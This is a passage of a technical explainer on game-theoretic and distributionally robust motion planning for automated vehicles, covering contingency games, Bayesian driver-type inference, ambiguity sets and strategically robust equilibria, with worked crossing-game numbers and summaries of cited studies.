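However, the crash rate rises from 0.5% to about 1%. When the other car does not brake, the ego vehicle still chooses Slow, and about 4.75 of the 95 encounters with pushy drivers end in a crash. The other five crashes involve pushy drivers who touched the brakes and then went anyway. Without the observation, the ego vehicle would have entered slowly and usually avoided them. Seeing the other car brake leads it to enter faster, and under its payoffs, the time this saves with 630 courteous drivers outweighs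 the extra crashes.

Free information cannot lower the expected payoff of a planner whose probabilities are right, because the planner can ignore it. Such information can, however, raise or lower the crash rate. If the ego vehicle always watched for two seconds, and its observations in each second were independent, it would choose Go only after seeing the car brake in both. Its expected payoff would rise to 7.31 and its crash rate would fall to 0.07%.

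A cap on crash probability can even make information harmful. If the limit is 1% at the moment of decision, the ego vehicle is allowed to choose Slow without looking, and it averages 6.2 points. If it looks first and the car brakes, it is still allowed to choose Go, because the risk is then 0.8%. But if the car does not brake, Slow has a risk of 1.3%, so the ego vehicle has to stop. Looking first therefore lowers its average to 5.8 points, while its overall crash rate stays at 0.5%.

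### Planning one start and several continuations

A moving car has to act while it is still gathering evidence about the other driver, and a poor choice in the first second may leave it unable to stop if that driver turns out to be pushy. Contingency planning deals with this by choosing a first stretch of the trajectory from which the car can continue safely for every type of driver on the planner's list.

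*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian in the middle of the road who may walk on or turn back. A car that plans only for the more likely direction may hit the pedestrian. A car that tries to avoid both possible paths for the whole length of its plan has no way past, so it brakes hard. But because the pedestrian's direction will soon be obvious, the car can slow a little for now, then either pass on one side or brake and pass on the other, depending on which way the pedestrian goes.

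The planner repeats these steps throughout the encounter:

1. It lists the possible types and assigns a probability to each.
2. It estimates the branching time, the moment at which it expects to know the type.
3. It computes one trajectory for each type, together with that type's likely response, and requires all the trajectories to be identical until the branching time.
4. It carries out the first step of the shared stretch.
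5. It observes the other road user, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and plans again.

In the third step, the ego vehicle minimises

Σ *b*(*θ*) · *J*(*z*_*θ*, *h*_*θ*),

where *b*(*θ*) is the probability of type *θ*, *z*_*θ* is the ego vehicle's trajectory for that type, *h*_*θ* is the other road user's trajectory and *J* is the ego vehicle's cost. Each version of the other road user minimises its own cost and responds only to the trajectory meant for its type. The result is a game in which the ego vehicle faces several possible opponents at once, although only one of them exists. Peters and colleagues call it a contingency game.

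The probabilities affect the shared stretch. If the pedestrian will probably go left, the car's first movement favours that case, but the plan still includes a safe continuation for the other case.

### When the type becomes known

Planners that reason about types differ mainly in when they expect to learn the type:

| Approach | Assumption about the opponent's type |
|---|---|
| Single guess | The most likely type is certain from the start |
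| Multi-hypothesis game | The type stays unknown for the whole plan |
| Contingency game | The type becomes fully known at the branching time |
| Branch model predictive control | The type becomes clearer at each branch, or fully known after the first branch in simpler versions |
| Bayesian game | Each road user knows its own type and has only probabilities for the others' |

The first two are extreme cases of a contingency game. If branching happens at the first step, the trajectories share nothing, and the planner has to pick one, usually the one for the most likely type. If branching happens only at the end of the plan, there is a single trajectory, which has to suit every type.

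Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, create one copy of the other driver for each hypothesis and use the hypotheses' probabilities to determine who has to avoid a collision. Formally, only the copies have to keep clear of the ego vehicle. But the ego vehicle multiplies each copy's cost by the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) of that hypothesis and adds the result to its own cost. At a probability of 10% the multiplier is 0.11, and at 99% it is 99. The ego vehicle therefore makes way for a likely copy and mostly ignores an unlikely one, which has to avoid it.

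This works for a driver who might change lanes, since such a driver will normally check that the lane is free. It works less well for pushy drivers because, if they are rare, the planner relies on them to avoid the collision, and they may not do so.

Branch model predictive control represents the possible futures as a tree, like the scenario trees of Qi and colleagues. In its general form, the tree branches at every step and the planner's belief changes along each path. Because the number of paths grows so quickly, *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025) uses a tree that branches only once, at its root. After that, the planner assumes that the other driver's behaviour stays the same and that the ego vehicle knows which behaviour it is. Solving this tree took about a millisecond on average.

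In a Bayesian game, the other drivers can be uncertain too. Every road user has a type, and all start with the same probabilities for those types. At a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's plan minimises its expected cost over the types the others might have. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, show that a contingency game is a special case in which the types are perfectly correlated and the ego vehicle's trajectories share an initial segment.

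They also show that both can be solved as potential games if the collision costs are symmetric. This reduced the computing time for a contingency game from 0.275 to 0.006 seconds with two hypotheses, and from 22.8 to 0.059 seconds with ten, which makes longer lists of types practical. The assumption of shared probabilities is harder to justify on a road, because a human driver may have a very different idea of how automated vehicles behave.

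### Branching too early

A contingency plan can be unsafe if it branches before the planner can reliably tell which type of driver it faces. In the crossing game, a planner that assumes it will know the type after one second predicts an average of 9 points. With one second of watching, it can actually average 7.01, and only if it continues to allow for both types. If it instead commits to the likelier type at that point, the ego vehicle always goes, because "courteous" is still likelier whether or not the other car has braked. It then crashes in 10% of encounters and averages −1 point. If it commits after two seconds, it stops for drivers who have not braked at all, crashes in about 1% of encounters and averages 7.2 points before the penalty for delay is subtracted.

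In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) tested early branching in simulation. An automated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while an oncoming car either turned left or went straight. One contingency planner branched after 0.33 seconds, a time chosen by rule of thumb. Another branched after the longest time it could take to reach 90% confidence about the oncoming car's manoeuvre.

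To find this time, Bajcsy and colleagues treated the planner's belief as something the other driver could influence. At each moment, the driver picks the action that keeps the planner uncertain for longest, but only from actions with a probability of at least 27% given the driver's true goal. Without that restriction, the driver could hide the goal by abandoning it. They calculated the longest time for each of the two goals and used the larger value.

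The average results were as follows. A negative gap means that the cars overlapped:

| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to goal | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both manoeuvres throughout | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Uniform | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
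| Branches at the longest learning time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branches at the longest learning time | Uniform | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at the longest learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

Early branching led to collisions when the planner started with a uniform or wrong belief. With a uniform belief, it also brought the car only slightly closer to its goal than guarding against both manoeuvres throughout. The planner that waited for the longest learning time got much closer to the goal and kept a positive average gap whatever its initial belief. The gaps had standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.9 m, so some runs may still have ended in collisions. Bajcsy and colleagues chose the 0.33-second rule to show the effect of an uninformed branching time, so it is not representative of the rules that engineers use.

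Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time more optimistically. For each type, their planner assumes that the other road user behaves exactly as predicted and counts the steps until its belief in that type is nearly certain, which for two types means about 96%. The branching time is the longest of these times. In the crossing game, a courteous driver who brakes as expected takes one second to identify and a pushy driver who never brakes takes five, so the branching time is five seconds. A courteous driver who behaves ambiguously could take longer to identify than this estimate allows.

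In the simulations, which used 70 starting positions, either a pedestrian stepped into the road or a car ahead might change lanes. The planner started with a uniform belief, and the simulated people followed their predicted paths more or less closely. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed much more often than the others, which each failed in fewer than 1% of runs. The contingency planner also had lower costs than one designed on the assumption that the type would never become known.

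One version always assumed that the type would be known one step later, after 0.2 seconds. It too failed in fewer than 1% of runs, although this assumption seems even riskier than the 0.33-second rule, but it lost efficiency. It probably failed so rarely because it replanned every 0.2 seconds with an updated belief, so it never had to follow a branch while the type was still uncertain. Early branching can still be dangerous with replanning, because a planner that always assumes the type will be known at the next step may keep postponing braking until the car can no longer stop.

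### Results from planners that learn

Huang and colleagues separated the benefit of considering several types from the benefit of updating their probabilities. They ran 500 simulations each of a crossing and a merge, in which the ego vehicle knew how likely the others' preferred speeds were but not the speeds themselves. It planned again every two seconds. The table gives its average deviation from its preferred speed and the average smallest gap:

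| Planner | Crossing: speed deviation | Crossing: gap | Merge: speed deviation | Merge: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest type, no updating | 0.568 m/s | 2.389 m | 0.486 m/s | 2.115 m |
| Likeliest type, with updating | 0.504 m/s | 2.873 m | 0.472 m/s | 2.202 m |
| All types, no updating | 0.522 m/s | 2.828 m | 0.458 m/s | 2.347 m |
| All types, with updating | 0.482 m/s | 2.953 m | 0.418 m/s | 2.318 m |

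At the crossing, updating helped both planners in both respects. In the merge, it helped the planner that considered all types keep its speed but reduced the gap by 3 cm. This difference is too small to mean much by itself, but it is in the same direction as the result in the crossing game, where the planner used better information to save time and accepted slightly more risk.

Planning only for the most likely type was most dangerous when the types were almost equally likely. In one run, the planner assigned a 51% probability to each of two cars slowing down, tried to cross in front of both, and collided when they did the opposite. The planner that considered all types crossed safely from the same start. In all these simulations, the other cars had access to everyone's intentions and followed the equilibrium, which makes the test easier for a planner that assumes they will.

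Zhang and colleagues tested their planner on 100 four-second scenarios from recordings of real merges. The planner can move to a line between the two lanes and wait there for the other driver to react before it commits, and its cost function rewards it for learning what that driver intends. When the other cars repeated their recorded movements, neither this planner nor a version without branches that planned for a Nash equilibrium had any collisions. The branching planner usually kept a larger safety margin, but it made slightly less progress because it often began by probing.

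Planners that counted on the other car to cooperate collided in these replays. They did well when the other cars could react, because the simulated drivers behaved as the planners assumed. The two tests err in opposite directions, since a recorded car can never make way and the simulated drivers may do so too readily.

*Driving is a Game* uses Bayes' rule in a different way. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, do not estimate a driver type. Their method, Bayesian iterative best response, starts with a learned forecast that gives each nearby car several possible trajectories. The cars, including the ego vehicle, then take turns to reweight their trajectories, much as in Sun and colleagues' algorithm:

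new weight = old weight × exp(*c* × *R*),

where *R* is the trajectory's reward given the others' current weights and *c* is a confidence between 0 and 1. For each of the other cars, *c* is the probability that the game-based forecast explains its recent movements better than the original one. Bayes' rule updates it as the car moves. If a trajectory has a reward of −2, full confidence cuts its weight to 14% of the old value, but a confidence of 0.1 cuts it only to 82%. If a driver has not been reacting as the game predicts, the ego vehicle therefore stops counting on that driver to make way.

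Distelzweig and colleagues compared the method with a simpler planner that chose from the same candidate trajectories but assumed other cars would keep their speed. With learned models controlling the other cars, the method scored 70.0 out of 100 in difficult lane changes, compared with 63.4 for the simpler planner. In randomly selected ordinary scenarios, the method scored lower than the simpler planner, at 86.5 compared with 89.5. There were only 30 lane-change scenarios, but the results fit the idea that reasoning about reactions helps where drivers have to negotiate. The confidence estimate itself improved the time-to-collision score, mostly in the lane changes, and had no consistent effect on the other scores.

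### Drivers who fit no type or change their minds

The main objection to learning a driver's type is that the planner's list of types may not include one like the actual driver. Bayes' rule divides all of the planner's belief among the listed types, however badly they fit. Suppose one driver in a hundred brakes on approach and then goes after all. A planner whose list contains only pushy and courteous drivers assigns a probability of 99.2% to this driver being courteous and chooses Go. These drivers would raise its crash rate from about 1% to about 2%.

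Small errors in the assumed behaviour of a type also matter. If pushy drivers touch their brakes 15% of the time instead of the 5% the planner assumes, looking first averages 6.11 points with a crash rate of 1.9%. The ego vehicle would have done better to roll in slowly without looking.

Most of the evidence for these planners does not address the objection, because the tests by Bajcsy and colleagues, Peters and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all drew their simulated road users from the planner's own list. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a suitable list in advance and relies on replanning when circumstances change.

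One response is to make the list longer. Huang and colleagues represented the other driver's preferred speed with ten values instead of two, much as Bernhard did with following gaps. The extra values cover drivers who are more or less pushy than expected, but not those who behave in a different way altogether, and a longer list can take longer to narrow down.

Another approach is to prepare a cautious policy that does not depend on identifying the driver correctly. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* describes a crossing where each oncoming driver is either cooperative or aggressive. A policy trained by trial and error on one mix of drivers succeeded in 49.6% of runs across other mixes. A penalty for driving like this first policy made a second one slower and more careful, and it succeeded in 88.5% of runs.

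The second policy's success rate rose to 95.4% when half of its training runs began in situations that the first policy had reached. A backup plan has to work from wherever the original plan has left the car. A controller that simulated both policies against the driver types it had not yet ruled out, and chose the safer one, avoided collisions in every mix tested. But the controller's list of possible types already included both types in these mixes, so the experiment tested only unfamiliar combinations of known types.

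Distelzweig and colleagues' confidence estimate gives the planner another kind of fallback, letting it return to the original forecast when the game-based one fits badly. Because the estimate only compares the two forecasts, it would not reveal that both were wrong. To detect that, a planner has to measure how well its best model fits in absolute terms.

Drivers can also change their behaviour during an encounter. In one of Zhang and colleagues' recorded merges, the car behind the gap slowed for a second and then sped up. All the planners shown began to change lanes and later tried to return. One detected the danger too late and collided, while the branching planner returned to its lane with the most room to spare. Its model assumes that the other driver's behaviour stays the same, but it could respond to the change because it revised its belief each time it planned.

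A planner that assumes a driver's type is fixed is slow to revise its belief when the driver's behaviour changes. Suppose a driver in the crossing game brakes for three seconds and then stops braking. By then, the planner's belief that the driver is "pushy" has fallen to about 0.004%, and it takes six more seconds without braking to exceed 2.2%, the point at which the planner switches from Go to Slow. If the planner instead assumes a 2% chance each second that the driver changes type, one second without braking is enough. But it can then never assign more than about 98% probability to the driver still being courteous a second later. Zhang and colleagues' update rule has a term for such changes, but they set the probability of a change to zero.

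## Planning when the probabilities may be somewhat wrong

Even a planner that learns which driver it faces ends up acting on estimated probabilities, and it may have estimated them from too few drivers or with the wrong list of types. It can allow for this by planning with a set of probabilities instead of a single estimate. An ambiguity set is a collection of probability distributions near the planner's estimate, any of which might be the true one. For each action, the planner finds the distribution in the set that gives the lowest expected payoff. It then chooses the action for which this lowest payoff is highest:

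max over *a* of min over *q* in *B* of Σ *q*(*b*) · *u*(*a*, *b*),

where *B* is the ambiguity set and the sum runs over the opponent's actions. Planning in this way is called distributionally robust. If the set contains only the estimate, the rule gives the ordinary best response. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule gives the security strategy.

Suppose that the planner in the crossing game estimates that the opponent goes 1% of the time, and that this estimate may be wrong by up to *ε* in either direction. Both Go and Slow do worse the more often the opponent goes, so the worst case for each is an opponent that goes with probability 1% + *ε*. The planner therefore keeps choosing Go until *ε* reaches about 1.2 percentage points, then Slow until about 43 points, and Stop after that:

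| Allowed error *ε* | Choice | Lowest expected payoff in the set | Expected payoff if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 point | Go | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| 5 points | Slow | 6.92 | 7.82 |
| 20 points | Slow | 4.22 | 7.82 |
| 50 points | Stop | 0 | 0 |

With *ε* at 5 percentage points, the planner chooses Slow, which averages 1.08 points less per encounter than Go if the planner's estimate is right. If the opponent instead goes 6% of the time, Slow averages 6.92 points and crashes in 0.3% of encounters, while Go averages 3.4 points and crashes in 6%.

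In this game, the rule amounts to planning for a pushier opponent. In other situations, the worst distribution depends on the action the planner is considering. With the undecided pedestrian in the middle of the road, the worst case is that they walk on if the car passes in front, and that they turn back if it passes behind. The planner then has to search the set of distributions separately for each action.

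### Measuring the distance between two distributions

A modeller has to define which distributions count as near the estimate. One measure of nearness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With two actions, as in the table, it is the difference in the probability of going. A radius of 0.05 allows up to five percentage points of probability to move from any action to any other.

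Wasserstein distance also takes into account how different the actions are. It comes from the theory of optimal transport and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose the opponent can Yield, Creep or Go, and the modeller sets a distance of 1 between Yield and Creep, 1 between Creep and Go, and 2 between Yield and Go. A budget of 0.05 then allows five percentage points of probability to move from Yield to Creep, but only two and a half from Yield to Go. This suits a driver whom the planner expects to yield and who is more likely to creep forward than to drive straight through. If every pair of actions is 1 apart, the simplest form of Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

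Kullback-Leibler divergence measures relative changes in probability. If *p* is the estimate and *q* is another distribution,

*D*(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*b*) · log(*q*(*b*) / *p*(*b*)).

With an estimate of 1%, a radius of 0.0052 is just large enough to include an opponent that goes 2.2% of the time, the rate at which the planner switches to Slow. With an estimate of 0.01%, the same radius includes only opponents that go at most 0.24% of the time. If the estimate is zero, the divergence is infinite for any opponent that ever goes, because the formula divides by zero.

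This can easily happen with little data. If a planner sees 20 drivers at a crossing and all of them yield, counting gives an estimate that drivers never go. A Kullback-Leibler set around that estimate contains no driver who goes, however large its radius, so the planner chooses Go. A total variation set with a radius of 5 percentage points includes drivers who go 5% of the time, so the planner chooses Slow. The conditional value at risk described earlier has the same weakness as the Kullback-Leibler set, because it multiplies the probability of going by up to 20, which leaves a probability of zero unchanged. Exchanging *q* and *p* in the formula removes the infinity. Adding one imaginary driver of each kind to the count also removes it, by raising the estimated probability of going from zero to 1 in 22.

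### Equilibria between cautious players

The estimate at the centre of an ambiguity set can also come from game theory. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, centre each player's set on what the other player does in equilibrium. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player's strategy gives it the best worst-case payoff against all the strategies within a distance *ε* of the other's equilibrium strategy:

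*pᵢ** ∈ arg max over *pᵢ* of min over *σ* in *B*_*ε*(*pⱼ**) of *Uᵢ*(*pᵢ*, *σ*).

This is a Nash equilibrium when *ε* is zero. When *ε* is so large that the set contains every strategy, both players use their security strategies. A quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, assumes that each player knows the other's exact probabilities, including the effect of noise.

In the two-action crossing game, the two equilibria in which exactly one car goes remain until *ε* reaches 1/11, or about 9 percentage points. Above that, the only equilibrium is the standoff. Below it, both equilibria still exist, so allowing for error doesn't determine which car goes first.

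The mixed equilibrium changes gradually with *ε*. Each car now goes with probability 1/11 − *ε*, because it must be indifferent between going and not going when the other goes *ε* more often than expected. When *ε* is about 4.5 percentage points, each car goes 4.5% of the time instead of 9.1%. The probability of a crash drops from 0.83% to 0.21%, and each car's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.23 points because the other car's caution makes going safer.

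Lanzetti and colleagues found similar gains in several standard games and call the effect "coordination via robustification". In one of their examples, a route-choice game where opening an extra road can make both drivers' journeys longer, cautious players had shorter travel times. Caution makes no difference in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because Nash strategies in those games are already security strategies.

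A strategically robust equilibrium exists under the same conditions that guarantee a mixed Nash equilibrium, so every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one. Computing it looks harder, because the ambiguity set contains infinitely many strategies. Lanzetti and colleagues avoid searching the set by replacing the limit *ε* with a price. They imagine an adversary who can exchange the opponent's action *b* for any other action *b*′ but has to pay *λ* times the distance between the two. The player then chooses its strategy and the price together to maximise

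−*λε* + E[min over *b*′ of {*Uᵢ*(*pᵢ*, *b*′) + *λ* · *d*(*b*, *b*′)}],

where E averages over the opponent's equilibrium strategy. (This is the version for the simplest Wasserstein distance.) For Go in the crossing game, the best price is 110 points, which is exactly what the ego vehicle loses if an opponent goes instead of yielding. Allowing for an error of *ε* therefore lowers the value of Go by 110*ε*.

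Written this way, a best response is the solution of a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. Lanzetti and colleagues use this to show that finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD, the same complexity class as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, and is no harder in that sense. With two players, the same software can compute both kinds of equilibrium. However, even Nash equilibria can take a long time to compute in large games.

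### The family and the automated vehicle

Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate the idea with a father and daughter who want to cross a street as an automated vehicle approaches. The vehicle can Maintain its speed, Decelerate or Stop, and the family can Wait or Cross. The vehicle's payoff is highest if it maintains its speed while the family waits, somewhat lower if it decelerates, and zero if it stops. If the family crosses while the vehicle maintains its speed, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. The penalties for a conflict are much smaller if the vehicle has decelerated, because emergency manoeuvres are still possible. The family receives a positive payoff for crossing safely and a small penalty for waiting.

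The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits. In another, the vehicle stops and the family crosses. The third is mixed, and it gives the vehicle a negative payoff if the family crosses any more often than expected. If both sides use their security strategies, the vehicle stops and the family waits, so neither proceeds. None of these solutions has the vehicle slow down and pass while the family waits.

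Lanzetti and colleagues measure error by total variation, so *ε* runs from 0 to 1. The equilibria change as follows:

| *ε* | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Maintain and Wait; Stop and Cross; a mixed equilibrium |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate and Wait; Stop and Cross; a mixed equilibrium |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate and Wait |
| 0.66 and above | Stop and Wait |

The family waits in equilibrium, so the worst family strategy for the vehicle in its set is to cross with probability *ε*. Once 3% of families cross, decelerating has a higher average payoff for the vehicle than maintaining its speed, and the payoff also varies less, so the vehicle switches from Maintain to Decelerate.

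Decelerate and Wait is the only equilibrium over a wide range of *ε*, which Lanzetti and colleagues present as a strength. How far the range extends depends on the payoffs. The vehicle switches to Stop when the expected payoff of decelerating reaches zero, which happens only when about two families in three cross. This implies that the vehicle loses only about half as much in a conflict after decelerating as it gains by slowly passing a waiting family. If it lost five times as much as it gains, the range would end at about 0.17.

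The equilibrium is also unique only if the family is cautious. Stop and Cross disappears at *ε* = 0.11 because the family then allows for an 11% chance that the vehicle will not stop. If the family fully trusts the vehicle to stop, this equilibrium remains however cautious the vehicle is. The example uses the same *ε* for both sides, but the method allows different values, and an engineer can choose only the vehicle's.

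### Do human drivers behave this way?

Lanzetti and colleagues call Decelerate and Wait the natural solution and suggest that most human drivers would follow it. They base this on the payoffs and do not test it on drivers.

The closest evidence concerns Nash equilibria. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether conventional game theory is enough to describe such encounters. It compared four models, which combined two ways of setting the payoffs with two ways of solving the game, and concluded that drivers and pedestrians do not behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts. This result removes Nash play as a rival explanation, but it does not favour strategic robustness over noisy choice or any other departure from Nash. The study could not have tested the equilibrium of Lanzetti and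 colleagues, whose paper appeared two years later.

In the equilibrium, the driver always slows down without stopping and the pedestrian always waits. Real drivers sometimes stop and real pedestrians sometimes cross in front of them, so the equilibrium describes a common pattern at best. The game also has no priority rule, which at many crossings would give the pedestrian the right to go first.

Even a driver who slows down would be weak evidence for the theory. A driver who expects every family to wait but allows for an error of 10 percentage points behaves exactly like one who believes that 10% of families cross. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to measure what drivers expect as well as what they do. For example, the experimenter could tell two groups of drivers that 2% of pedestrians cross, and give the first group good reason to trust that figure and the second little reason.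 If drivers allow for error, the second group should slow down more.

### Letting the amount of data set the size of the set

A planner can also choose the size of its ambiguity set based on how much data it has. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control and Markov Systems*, do this for an automated vehicle that meets a human driver at a crossing. The planner's scenario tree branches at each step according to whether the human brakes or drives through, so six steps give 64 possible sequences of decisions. The planner has to learn from data how the probability of each decision depends on how soon the two cars will reach the crossing.

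The method works in four stages:

1. The planner fits a logistic model, a standard formula for turning measurements into a probability, to *n* recorded decisions.
2. A theorem from learning theory limits the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the fitted ones. With probability 1 − *α*, it is at most *r* = (*BR*/√*n*) · (2 + √(2 log(2/*α*))), where *B* and *R* limit the size of the measurements and of the model's parameters.
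3. The average could hide large errors in some situations, so the planner uses the larger radius √*r* for the ambiguity set in each situation.
4. At every branching point of the tree, the planner assumes the worst probabilities in the set, both when it calculates its expected cost and when it limits the risk of coming too close to the other car.

Because of the √*n*, reducing the error limit *r* by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much data.

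Börve and colleagues compared their planner with two others in the simulation. A fully robust planner ignored the probabilities and had to keep its distance whatever the human decided, while an ideal planner knew the true probabilities. Both cars started 15 m from the crossing at 20 km/h, and the ego vehicle made one six-second plan without replanning. The permitted risk of coming too close was 10%.

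| Planner | Expected cost | Ego vehicle crosses first | Comes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully robust | 188.55 | 1.71% | 0% |
| Learned from 1,000 decisions | 45.32 | 50.00% | About 0% |
| Learned from a million | 30.50 | 50.31% | 0.12% |
| Learned from a billion | 24.36 | 55.90% | 1.22% |
| Knows the true probabilities | 18.85 | 58.76% | 2.92% |

The first thousand decisions bring the largest improvement, cutting the cost by three quarters with almost no added risk. Börve and colleagues conclude that a few very unlikely sequences of decisions were limiting the performance of the fully robust planner. That planner's objective may also explain part of the difference, because it gave unlikely sequences as much weight as likely ones.

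After that, progress is slow. Börve and colleagues suspect that their error limits are too cautious, and putting numbers into the formula supports this. With *BR* at 18, as in their example, and *α* at 5%, the radius √*r* is about 0.29 after a million decisions and 0.05 after a billion. With these radii around an estimate of 1%, the crossing-game planner would have to allow for opponents that go 15.5% and 5.6% of the time respectively, so it would choose Slow in both cases. It would need about ten trillion recorded decisions before it could choose Go. At a single crossing with steady traffic, seeing five drivers in 500 go would be enough. The formula requires far more data because it has to hold for any logistic model within the limits and any mix of situations.

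The guarantee for a single situation is also weaker than 95%. The true probabilities lie within the set in at least 67% of situations after a million decisions, and in at least 90% after a billion. These percentages apply to situations drawn from the same mix as the training data. A planner that pushes forward more than the recorded drivers did will meet a different mix, which the theorem does not cover.

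The method also assumes that the true model is one the planner can fit. The simulation met this assumption by design, because the simulated human followed the same kind of logistic model that the planner was fitting. The planner also knew exactly how the human would brake or drive on after each decision.

Real drivers may not fit the logistic formula. Suppose that attentive drivers almost never go once the ego vehicle is in front of them, but 5% are distracted and go anyway. A logistic curve that falls towards zero as the ego vehicle gets closer cannot level off at 5%. More data would then shrink the ambiguity set around the wrong probability until it no longer contained the right one. Because the set uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, it would also be narrowest where the estimated probability was close to zero.

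### Errors in whole trajectories

On a road, another driver may also depart from a forecast by steering or braking a little differently. Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, apply strategic robustness to this kind of error, although they developed and tested their method for small aircraft and not for cars. Each aircraft plans against an imaginary adversary that changes the other aircraft's control inputs so as to bring the two as close together as possible. The adversary has a limited budget:

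Σ ‖*uₖ* − *ûₖ*‖² ≤ *ε*²,

where *uₖ* is the planned input at step *k* and *ûₖ* is the changed one. For each moment in the plan, the adversary can use the whole budget to cause a near miss at that moment, since a single collision is a catastrophe whenever it happens.

The budget covers a lasting deviation in one direction, which independent noise does not. In the tests, a budget of 2 allowed the other aircraft to be 0.2 units off its planned position after one step and about 0.9 units off after 20. When two aircraft flew towards each other on nearly the same line, the method moved their paths apart. When they flew side by side, 2 units apart, it left the paths almost unchanged. The change was 2.3 times as large in the head-on case. Raising the penalty for being close instead moved the paths apart by similar amounts in both cases, even though the parallel flights needed little extra separation.

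The robust method took 1.4 to 2 times as long to compute as the ordinary one. With eight aircraft, it took 1.97 seconds instead of 1.36. It is this fast because the game remains a potential game, which requires the penalties for being close to be symmetric and all the aircraft to have the same linear equations of motion and the same budget. The tests measured only the shape of the paths and the computing time, not how often aircraft collided when one departed from its plan.

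*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) extends the idea to feedback control, in which each vehicle keeps reacting to the current situation instead of following a fixed plan. Instead of a fixed limit on how much it can change the other players' inputs, the adversary faces a penalty of *m* times the square of each change. If *m* is very large, the penalty deters the adversary from changing anything, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. As *m* approaches zero, with a separate penalty that keeps the adversary's inputs finite, the result approaches H-infinity control, an established method of designing controllers for the worst disturbance.

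One of their examples is a line of four vehicles in a single lane. Each of the three followers has a target gap of 20 units to the vehicle ahead. When the vehicles start only 5 units apart, the more cautious followers end up with gaps above 20, and the extra margin grows towards the back of the line. The gaps of less cautious followers approach 20 from below. If the vehicles start 20 units apart, the level of caution makes no difference. Caution can only be increased until *m* falls to about 154, below which the calculation is no longer well defined.

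In other experiments, on a network with one central player and four neighbours, caution raised the central player's cost from 2.45 to 4.51 when everyone behaved as expected. When two neighbours deliberately worked against the central player, caution lowered its cost from 19.70 to 9.18. Caution would therefore reduce the average cost if such sabotage happened in more than about 16% of cases.

In a milder test, two players steered a system together while one of them had a random, constant error in its control. The other player's median cost was 4.40 with caution and 5.18 without it, and its 95th-percentile cost was 33.0 with caution and 43.7 without it. When the error did little harm, the cautious player had a slightly higher cost than it would have had without caution. These results suggest that strategic robustness works much like insurance, but none of the experiments involved a human driver.

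### Ranges of probabilities in formal verification

Formal verification can also give guarantees that allow for errors in the probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games, one of the verification programs described earlier, to games in which the modeller gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. An imaginary player called nature then picks the worst values within these limits.

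Suppose the crash probability in the crossing game must be at most 1%. If the opponent goes between 5% and 15% of the time, Slow meets this limit, because its crash probability is at most 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75%. If the range extends to 25%, the crash probability can reach 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25%, and Slow no longer meets the limit.

When the other driver is an opponent who wants the ego vehicle to fail, nature, which sets the uncertain probabilities, can be placed on that driver's side. The game then becomes an ordinary game between two sides. He and Parker prove that the result is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players, so the program can find the worst probabilities once per step. In their tests, checking these games took about as long as checking games with exact probabilities.

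Drivers with their own goals are harder to handle. He and Parker define a robust Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium for every probability within the limits. Such an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose an opponent who intends to yield fails to do so between 1% and 5% of the time. Go is the best response at 1% and Slow at 5%, so no action is best throughout the range, and there is no robust Nash equilibrium in which the opponent intends to yield. The max-min rule still gives an answer, Slow, because its lowest expected payoff is 7.1, compared with 4.5 for Go.

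The limits also cannot make an event possible if the modeller has set its probability to zero, just as with a Kullback-Leibler set. He and Parker require every probability to be either exactly zero or above a positive lower limit, because their algorithms need to know in advance which transitions can occur.

### Who chooses *ε*?

None of these methods can determine how much error a planner should allow for, but an engineer can use data to set *ε* as the gap between the estimated probability and its upper confidence limit. If one driver in 100 went, the estimate is 1% and the upper 95% confidence limit is about 4.7%, so *ε* is 3.7 percentage points and the planner chooses Slow. If ten drivers in 1,000 went, the estimate is still 1% but the limit is about 1.7%, so *ε* is 0.7 points and the planner chooses Go.

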